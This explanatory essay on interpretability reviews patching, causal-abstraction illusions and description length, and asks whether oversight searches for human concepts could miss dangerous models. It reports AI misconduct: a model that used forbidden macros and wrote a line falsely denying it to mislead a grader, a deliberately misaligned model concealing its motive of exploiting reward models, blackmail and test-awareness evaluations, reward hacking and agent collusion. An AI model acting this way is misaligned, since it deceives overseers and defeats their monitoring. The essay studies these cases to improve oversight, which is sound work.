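Researchers test accounts of a network's internals in a similar way. In activation patching, they run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations of one part of it. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and put the saved activations into that part. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the part probably helps it recall where landmarks are. To test a single feature, they change the activations only along the feature's direction:

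patched activation = b + (p_a − p_b)·v

Here b is the activation for the second input, v is a direction of length 1, and p_a and p_b measure how far the two activations extend along v.

Intervening on a network's activations may produce an activation that no ordinary input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They also measured such departures from natural activations for three common methods, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions.

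An unnatural activation is harmless if later layers ignore the unnatural part. The danger is that it produces the predicted answer by activating a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. Grant and colleagues reduced the departures from natural activations by penalising them while learning the directions, and the patches remained as accurate as before. They consider this only a first step.

### A pathway that ordinary inputs do not use

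Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a patch can produce false evidence. Their toy network has three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

so the network simply copies x. The third unit does the work. The first varies with the input but cannot affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

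Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches in values from a run with input 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The runs differ by 4 on the first unit, and the patch splits that difference equally between the two units, so the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. It would also be 5 if this direction carried the input to the output, but neither unit contributes to the output on ordinary inputs.

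Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the language model GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave milk to", where the answer is "Mary". A direction among one layer's hidden units seemed to encode the order of the names. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. When they removed the part of the direction that later weights ignore, the reduction was only 13.5%, and replacing the whole layer's hidden activations produced no reduction at all. A direction in the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, held up much better, at 140.7% before the check and 127.5% after it. (Above 100%, the model usually prefers the wrong name.)

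Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, dispute this reading in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that the patch with the 46.7% effect changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a network often contribute to one signal, so a part can matter without changing the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, for learning each direction from one pair of facts and testing it on the same pair.

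They object mainly to the check, because a genuine feature may lie partly in directions that later weights ignore, so removing those directions can weaken it too. When they applied the check to the toy network's third unit, which actually produces the output, the output fell from 5 to 1.8.

That figure depends on a choice of scale. After the check, the remaining part of the third unit's direction is shorter than 1. Stretching it back to length 1, as the patching formula requires, restores the output to 5, but the misleading direction then also gives 5. Without stretching, the misleading direction gives 2.6, more than the real one. In this tiny network, the check cannot separate the two directions either way.

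The GPT-2 result is more informative because replacing the whole layer did not have the effect that changing one direction within it had. Makelov and colleagues accept that the layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel, but doubt that this happens in as many layers as their analysis would imply. Wu and colleagues see such cases as facts about how networks represent information, not as illusions. On either view, patching the direction alone does not fully show what the layer contributes on ordinary inputs.

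### Mappings that fit anything

A more general search begins with an algorithm that the network might be following.

1. Write down the algorithm with its intermediate steps, such as checking whether the last digits of a sum add up to more than 9.
2. Train a mapping that converts activations into new coordinates, and assign one coordinate to an intermediate step.
3. Run the network on two inputs, copy that coordinate from one run into the other, and convert the result back into activations.
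4. Check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap.

The score is the share of swaps that match. Trying every swap is usually impractical, so researchers estimate the score from a random sample, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently flexible mapping can make any algorithm for a task fit any network that performs the task. They assume, among other things, that different inputs produce different activations and that some activation can produce each possible output. The mapping can then identify the inputs from their activations, look up the answer that the algorithm would give after the swap, and supply an activation that produces that answer. Because the mapping itself contains the algorithm, the fit is possible whether or not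 the network uses that algorithm.

This also happened in practice, when a flexible mapping scored 100% on the task with two names using language models with random weights. It scored badly when the test sentences used names absent from its training, so testing on new material catches at least some of these false matches. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a mapping should be.

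Many researchers allow only linear mappings, which avoids the theorem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known examples of pretrained large language models representing such an intermediate step nonlinearly, but a linear search is poorly suited to finding them. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists other partial remedies, including giving each step its own part of the network and changing several steps at once.

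Linear mappings can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a slightly extended rotation to look for "carry the one" in Llama 3.1 8B. The swaps worked well, changing answers by ten as the schoolbook method predicts. But the mapping had combined two separate directions, one that distinguished sums with a carry from sums without, and another that could push the answer up or down by ten. Removing both directions lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random directions. Other parts of the model might have compensated, so this is strong evidence against the carry explanation but not proof.

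They also found a mapping for a rule that no competent speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Nobody would believe that explanation. But many people learned to add by carrying the one, so a researcher who explained a model's addition that way might stop checking once the swaps worked. A familiar hypothesis can therefore pass an intervention test for the wrong reasons.

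Another check is to compare ordinary activations with the altered ones. For a genuine grammatical feature, ordinary activations already lay in the regions that produced the matching outputs. For the carry, they lay between those regions, and the swap pushed them out. This comparison doesn't require judging whether the feature is familiar.

### Networks with a known mechanism

Explanation methods are easier to judge when researchers already know how the network works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to build such a network. Researchers can compile a simple program directly into its weights, or train it so that its internal steps follow a chosen algorithm. They then run an explanation method on the network and measure how much of the mechanism the method recovers.

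*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) takes the second approach. It trains networks so that swapping values inside them has the same effect as the corresponding swap in the algorithm, and so that parts outside the intended mechanism don't affect the output. These networks are more realistic than compiled ones. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that success on compiled networks may not carry over to networks that nobody designed, and the same may be true of success on *InterpBench*.

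Another problem for non-human features is that people usually write the algorithms. One of InterpBench's larger examples is the task with two names, which researchers had already explained in terms such as "find the repeated name". A method that detects only human concepts could do very well on such a benchmark. The artificial activations that Korznikov and colleagues built from random directions avoid this problem, but they contain features without any computation.

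Researchers could instead generate programs at random, keep those that solve some prediction task, and train networks to follow them. Many of the intermediate steps would have no name, but researchers would still know the correct explanation exactly. If a method recovered human-written programs much better than random ones of similar complexity, the gap would directly measure its bias.

### How long the description has to be

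An explanation can also be judged by how much it compresses. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) argues that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities. The minimum description length principle, which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) sets out, makes this precise:

total length = L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model, and L(D | M) is the number needed to state the data given the model. For an explanation of a network, L(D | M) is the number of bits needed to correct the explanation's wrong predictions. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) explains why both terms are necessary. Minimising only L(M) favours rules that are too crude, while minimising only L(D | M) favours a list of every case.

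Suppose a network gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers, half of them "yes". Listing them takes 1,000 bits. A familiar rule takes 100 bits to state and is right 80% of the time, and correcting its errors takes about 722 bits, for a total of 822. An unfamiliar rule takes 300 bits to state and is right 98% of the time. Correcting its errors takes about 141 bits, for a total of 441, so it is much the better explanation by this measure.

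The result depends on the language used to describe the rules. English has short words for familiar concepts, so stating the unfamiliar rule in English might take 700 bits. Its total would then be 841 bits, slightly more than the familiar rule's. More data reduces the familiar rule's advantage, because each rule has to be stated only once. With 10,000 answers, the totals are about 7,319 bits for the familiar rule and 2,114 for the unfamiliar one.

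Some researchers now build description length into the method itself. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines a network's mechanisms as the set of components that gives the shortest description of its behaviour on each input. The components must be simple and faithful to the network, and as few as possible should be needed for any one input.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to a language model with 67 million weights. The method splits the weights into components that add up to the original weights. For each input, the network should behave normally when any combination of unneeded components is removed, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. This test is much stricter than removing one component at a time, because a backup can make an important component look unneeded if only one of them is removed.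 The training does not reward components for matching human concepts, although it assumes that the network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. The paper leaves open what kind of description should be short.

### When nobody can read a concept

These tests can show that an explanation is inaccurate, but a researcher with an unreadable latent also needs to know why it is unreadable. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in their paper on *Interpreto*, a software library for explaining language models, write that an uninterpretable concept may come from a bad model, a bad concept space (the set of directions learned by a method such as a sparse autoencoder) or a bad interpretation, and that researchers lack ways to determine which. However, the model isn't necessarily bad, since it may have learned a useful non-human feature.

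Labels are a weak guide to the answer. Poché and colleagues warn that they depend heavily on the instructions given to the language model that writes them. The first ten labels in one of their examples include "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators" and "Entity References". These are readable but hardly distinguish one concept from another. Poché and colleagues recommend applying several methods and comparing the results.

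The following procedure would narrow down the source.

1. Retrain the dictionary from several random starting points, and look for a latent that is active on the same inputs. If none appears, the concept space is the main suspect. Rare features are an exception, because autoencoders often miss them. Discard any latent that also appears when the network has random weights.
2. Test the latent's effect on the output by removing it and by swapping in values from other ordinary inputs. Compare the results with those for random directions, on inputs that played no part in finding the latent, and check that the altered activations stay within their normal range. If swaps work but removal does nothing, the latent may resemble the false "carry". If removal makes the network less accurate on new data, the latent probably belongs to something useful rather than to a fault in the model.
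3. Give the evidence to a second explainer, preferably a different model with different instructions, longer excerpts and examples of weak activity. Score its description by how well it predicts the latent on new text. If it succeeds, the first interpretation was at fault.
4. If the second explainer also fails, try teaching the concept to people with examples and feedback but no label. Test them on new examples, and compare them with a group that practised on unrelated ones. Success would show that the concept was unfamiliar but learnable.

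The invented latent that compares a word's position with the length of the previous sentence shows how this could work. It would recur in new dictionaries, and removing it would make the network worse at predicting where sentences end. If a second explainer given longer excerpts then found the rule, the problem would be with the first interpretation, and nobody would need to decide whether the rule seemed natural.

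Latents that pass the first two steps and fail the last two are the hardest to classify. Such a latent might be a feature beyond human understanding, or it might be half of a simpler feature that every dictionary splits in the same way. Repeating the search with a method that does not use a dictionary, such as decomposing the weights, would help to rule out the split. Until then, researchers could identify the latent by number and record when it is active and what it changes.

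## What unfamiliar features mean for overseeing AI systems

Some latents will probably stay unexplained however carefully researchers test them. That matters most to the people who oversee AI systems, because they search a model's activations for warning signs before its release and sometimes while it is in use. Non-human features raise a worry about these searches:

1. Overseers search for human concepts, such as deception or awareness of being tested.
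2. A model could behave just as badly because of features that match none of these concepts.
3. A search for the human concepts would then find nothing.
4. Overseers would take the clean result as evidence that the model was safe.

### Testing the premises

Overseers mostly search for human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues list deception, power seeking, flattery and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) among the things safety evaluations look for, and people had all of these concepts before they designed the tests.

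Some searches are more open, though. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of its activations and found repeated references to that language well before the model wrote any of it. This led them to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated responses.

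Overseers can also watch what a model does. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. If a model deletes a database, people can see that the database is gone even if they don't understand the feature that caused the deletion, though by then it may be too late to recover the data.

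No one has yet clearly shown a language model behaving badly because of a non-human feature, but the possibility is hard to dismiss. Pierucci and colleagues point out that calling a behaviour "self-preserving" describes what a model does, not how it selects the action. They mention simulated markets in which changing the incentives greatly changed how much AI agents colluded. This doesn't show that the agents had a concept of profit or self-interest, because each might have followed a rule about the others' recent output that happened to keep supply low. A search for the concept of conspiracy would then find nothing, although customers would still pay more. Such a rule could be easy to state, so a model that lacks the expected human concept isn't necessarily using a non-human one.

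A search for a human concept can also accidentally find a substitute that matches the concept only in ordinary cases. This might happen with a probe for deception, as with a probe for safe groups in KataGo.

How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how often the search catches a dangerous model. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous before the search, and d the chance that the search detects a dangerous model. If safe models never raise an alarm, then

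chance of danger after a clean result = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before it is searched, and the search never flags a safe model. If the search catches 90% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the chance of danger to 1.1%. But if half of dangerous models rely on features that the search always misses, the search catches only 45% of dangerous models overall, and a clean result lowers the chance only to 5.8%. An overseer who wrongly assumed the 90% rate would underestimate the danger by a factor of about five.

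### The diamond and the camera

Even if a model's concepts differ from human ones, overseers might be able to ask it ordinary questions and get true answers. The Alignment Research Center studies how to do this, and describes the core of the problem as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a story about an AI system that guards a diamond.

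The system contains a predictor, which takes a plan of action and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. The system then picks a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. One such plan might let a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and then take the diamond. The predicted video would show a safe diamond, even though the predictor must have represented the tampering somehow in order to predict that video.

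One remedy is to add a "reporter", a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on cases where they were sure of the answer. Two very different reporters could answer all of these training questions correctly.

- A direct translator works out the answer from what the predictor represents. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether that point is inside the vault.
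- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

The translator and the simulator give the same answer whenever the person would be right. If the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". Any mistakes in the training answers favour the simulator, because it reproduces them.

Penalising complicated reporters could favour the translator, since a simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think. Christiano and colleagues reply that the translator can become complicated too. A predictor that reasons about atoms needs a longer translation than one that reasons about solid objects, while the simulator stays about the same size. Training is therefore more likely to produce a simulator when the predictor's concepts are very unlike human ones. The simulator is an extreme case of anthropocentric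 bias, because all its answers sound right to people but none has to depend on what the predictor represents about the diamond.

Christiano and colleagues found possible counterexamples to several other penalties, though they thought some of these penalties were worth pursuing. They worry less about neat differences, such as atoms versus objects, than about messy ones. They suggest that language models may do some of their thinking in ways that are "quite alien" and have no short explanation.

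In the diamond example from "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", an overseer can ask whether the diamond is still in the room without understanding the predictor's concepts. This makes the problem smaller in one respect, because non-human features are mainly dangerous if they affect things people care about, and people can usually name those things.

It is hard to check the answers of a monitor that reads a model's activations. Denamganaï distinguishes truths about the text a model has read, about its internal state at one moment, and about its whole process, such as what it plans to do. People who don't already know what the model knows can check only claims about the text. But they could get those answers by reading the text themselves, so the monitor has an advantage only on claims they can't check.

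*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about itself and rewarded answers that matched its actual behaviour. External models trained on the same data did substantially worse, which suggests that the model was using information about itself that they lacked. On those questions, this reward removes the advantage of a human simulator, a model that reports what people would believe instead of what happened. But researchers can reward only answers they can check. The paper also notes that a model with limited self-knowledge can sincerely misdescribe what it did.

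### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs help auditors find the cause of a model's bad behaviour. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had deliberately misaligned. The researchers first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which are networks that score a model's responses during training. The study listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why.

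The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the target and, depending on the run, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To succeed, it had to report that the target knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models, not just list the habits.

Anthropic reports that agents without training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, then found NLA descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

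The sparse autoencoder was trained on general text and had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but agents using it did not find the concept that linked them. The output of an NLA trained two thirds of the way through the network also mentioned individual biases but not the concept that linked them. The successful NLA used a layer just before the middle, where earlier researchers had located a related feature, a hint that auditors of an unfamiliar model would not have.

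The missing concept can be stated in a sentence, and the researchers had put it into the model by writing about it in English, so these failures are not evidence of a non-human concept, even though they can look like it. The autoencoder probably missed the concept because general text rarely mentions it. In earlier experiments, agents succeeded with an autoencoder that was also trained on the invented documents. The later NLA's failure fits earlier research, which had not found the feature at later layers either. The choice of training data and layer was therefore enough to hide an ordinary idea and leave an account that was readable but incomplete. The experiment could not have shown whether the target also had non-human features, because an auditor had to state the cause in words to win.

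The NLA had an advantage because it began as a copy of the target, so its weights already reflected the invented documents. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits agents found. When agents could search only the first stage of training data, which contained the documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing.

If an audit detects 15% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the probability that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 8.6%. This estimate is too pessimistic if the auditor would notice the model's odd habits without finding their cause. But it suggests that, for now, failing to detect human concepts is a greater risk for overseers than failing to detect non-human ones.

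### Awareness of being tested

A model that behaves well only because it recognises a safety test might behave badly elsewhere. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 was aware of a test but did not write it down. They picked 50 random tokens from its responses in each transcript and had an NLA describe the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found it in any of the 50 descriptions.

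According to Anthropic, the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested 16% of the time in a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned it. The rate was 26% on problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai. It was above 5% in ten of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

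Nobody can observe the model's beliefs, so the researchers changed things that should affect those beliefs. They steered the model towards or away from its representation of being tested, and the NLA measure rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations. They also rewrote prompts from eleven evaluations to seem more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though some differences were within noise. These results are good evidence that the measure tracks something connected with tests. The researchers warn that a rate of 20% does not mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

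In the blackmail test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, the model did not blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Across all the blackmail transcripts, however, the NLA measure found awareness of being tested less often than the model openly wrote about it.

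Much of this shortfall probably comes from reading only 50 tokens of a response thousands of tokens long. Suppose the model states its suspicion in 40 tokens of a 4,000-token response, and the NLA would detect it at each of those 40 but at no others. The chance that 50 random tokens include at least one of them is about 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%, so the measure would miss the suspicion about 60% of the time. Sampling doesn't explain all of the shortfall, though, because the descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion did not mention it either.

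A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token is often impractical. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studies how to choose which tokens to read. It also tests whether an NLA still works on a modified copy of its original model, because training a new NLA for each copy would take more resources than the audit. On identical text, an unchanged NLA gave different answers for three copies trained to hint at different secret words, so its answers must have depended on something in the activations besides the text.

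A model might also behave differently in tests without having any concept of a test. It might respond to tidy wording or to names that sound invented, just as a classifier can separate huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A search for test awareness would find nothing, yet the model's good behaviour would still disappear outside the test. Researchers could check for this by comparing the model's behaviour on the original prompts and on realistic ones, without having to name the feature responsible.

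### Why dangerous concepts may be human ones

One reply to the worry about unfamiliar features is that the concepts that matter most for safety are human ones, because models learn mainly from human writing and act among people. A model that tries to deceive someone needs to represent what that person believes, or something close to it. To blackmail someone, it has to connect that person's secret with their fear of exposure.

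Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose a persona selection model, which Pierucci and colleagues summarise. They suggest that a language model first learns to imitate many kinds of character, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, people could understand the assistant's goals and habits in roughly human psychological terms. The view at the other extreme is that the underlying network is an agent that only plays the part of the assistant, and that its own goals may be "alien or inscrutable". Marks and colleagues treat this view as a hypothesis to test their own against.

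The reply is persuasive for deception, manipulation and blackmail, which work through people's beliefs. It is less persuasive for harms that need no model of a victim, such as insecure code or the price-fixing rule. Even for deception, the reply covers only part of the computation, because a model might have an ordinary concept of lying but lie only when an unfamiliar feature is active. A search would then find the concept without showing when the model would lie.

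Reinforcement learning further weakens the case for expecting models to use human concepts, because it rewards results whether or not the model reached them in a human way. AlphaZero is the extreme case, since it learned entirely by playing itself. Most language models learn from human text first, so they begin reinforcement learning with many human concepts. Nobody has measured how many of those concepts still govern their behaviour after long training on coding or mathematics.

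There is some evidence that recognisable signals survive. Reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating, is a product of training by reward. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies it and that probes can detect it in real time. This supports the reply for a kind of cheating that people already recognise, though the signal could represent something other than the human idea of cheating.

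In another case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a training task in which Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script claiming it hadn't. The NLA descriptions characterized this line as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model's written output never mentioned such a trick. The motive sounds very human, but NLAs may produce descriptions with human motives regardless of what the network computes.

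Researchers could also test Olah's curve on versions of a language model saved during reinforcement training, by measuring how much of each version's behaviour human concepts can explain. If that share fell as the model improved, and retraining the explanation methods didn't restore it, the result would count against the reply.

### A shift towards text

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work. The team now focuses mainly on safety research that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring misbehaviour that models do not mention and finding its causes. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but tools that translate activations into text have improved, and Anthropic now runs monitors based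 on them in production. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for safety (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

One of Lindsey's reasons is that models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that reasons internally doesn't have to put each step into words, so unfamiliar features may matter more, although unwritten reasoning can still use ordinary concepts.

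The new priorities could either reduce or increase anthropocentric bias. Judging a tool by whether it catches real misbehaviour is better than judging it by whether its output reads well. But a monitor tuned on misbehaviour that people have already recognised may do badly on other kinds. A project to explain the whole network would also have had to account for whatever its readable parts left out, while a monitor can be useful without doing so. Šekrst and Geld argue that unverified NLA descriptions bring back the problem they were supposed to solve, because people again take fluent text as a report of the process behind it.

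### What to report beside a clean result

When an audit finds no problems, overseers could make the result much harder to misread by reporting what the search left out. The table shows what such a report might look like for a hypothetical audit that found no sign of deception.

| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Concepts and layers searched | 40 concepts, in 2 of 60 layers |
| Tokens read | 50 of 4,000 in each response |
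| Variance unexplained | 30% at each layer searched |
| Effect of the unexplained part | Using reconstructed activations changed the model's action in 12 of 200 cases |
| Latents unlabelled | 140 of the 500 with the largest effect on the model's actions |
| Planted faults found | 18 of 20 with a nameable cause, 2 of 20 without one |

The choice of layers and tokens matters because the later NLA missed the motive in the audit, and random sampling probably missed written suspicion in the blackmail test. The unexplained variance should be read with the line below it, because a feature that accounts for little variance can still determine an action. The 12 changed actions show that the reconstructions lost or distorted something the model used, which might have been ordinary.

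Counting only the unlabelled latents that affect behaviour excludes those that are merely noisy or inactive. Labels should also meet Freiesleben's two conditions for representing a concept, as *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* recommends. Overseers could still monitor each of the 140 unlabelled latents by its number and investigate when one behaves unusually.

A list of concepts may also show signs of being incomplete. *Concept frustration* (2026) describes how omitting information that helps with a task can create contradictions between the listed concepts. An audit could report these contradictions without identifying the missing concept.

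The planted faults are the most useful line in the table because they measure how often the whole procedure works. Researchers could plant a fault without a nameable cause by training a model to misbehave under an odd condition, such as the earlier rule about sentence lengths. The auditors would only have to notice that something was wrong, even if they could not name the condition. In the example, they caught 90% of the faults with a nameable cause and 10% of the others. Suppose those rates held for real faults and the chance that a model was dangerous was 10% before the audit. An audit that found nothing would lower that chance to 1.1% if all dangerous models relied on nameable concepts, and to 9.1% if none did.
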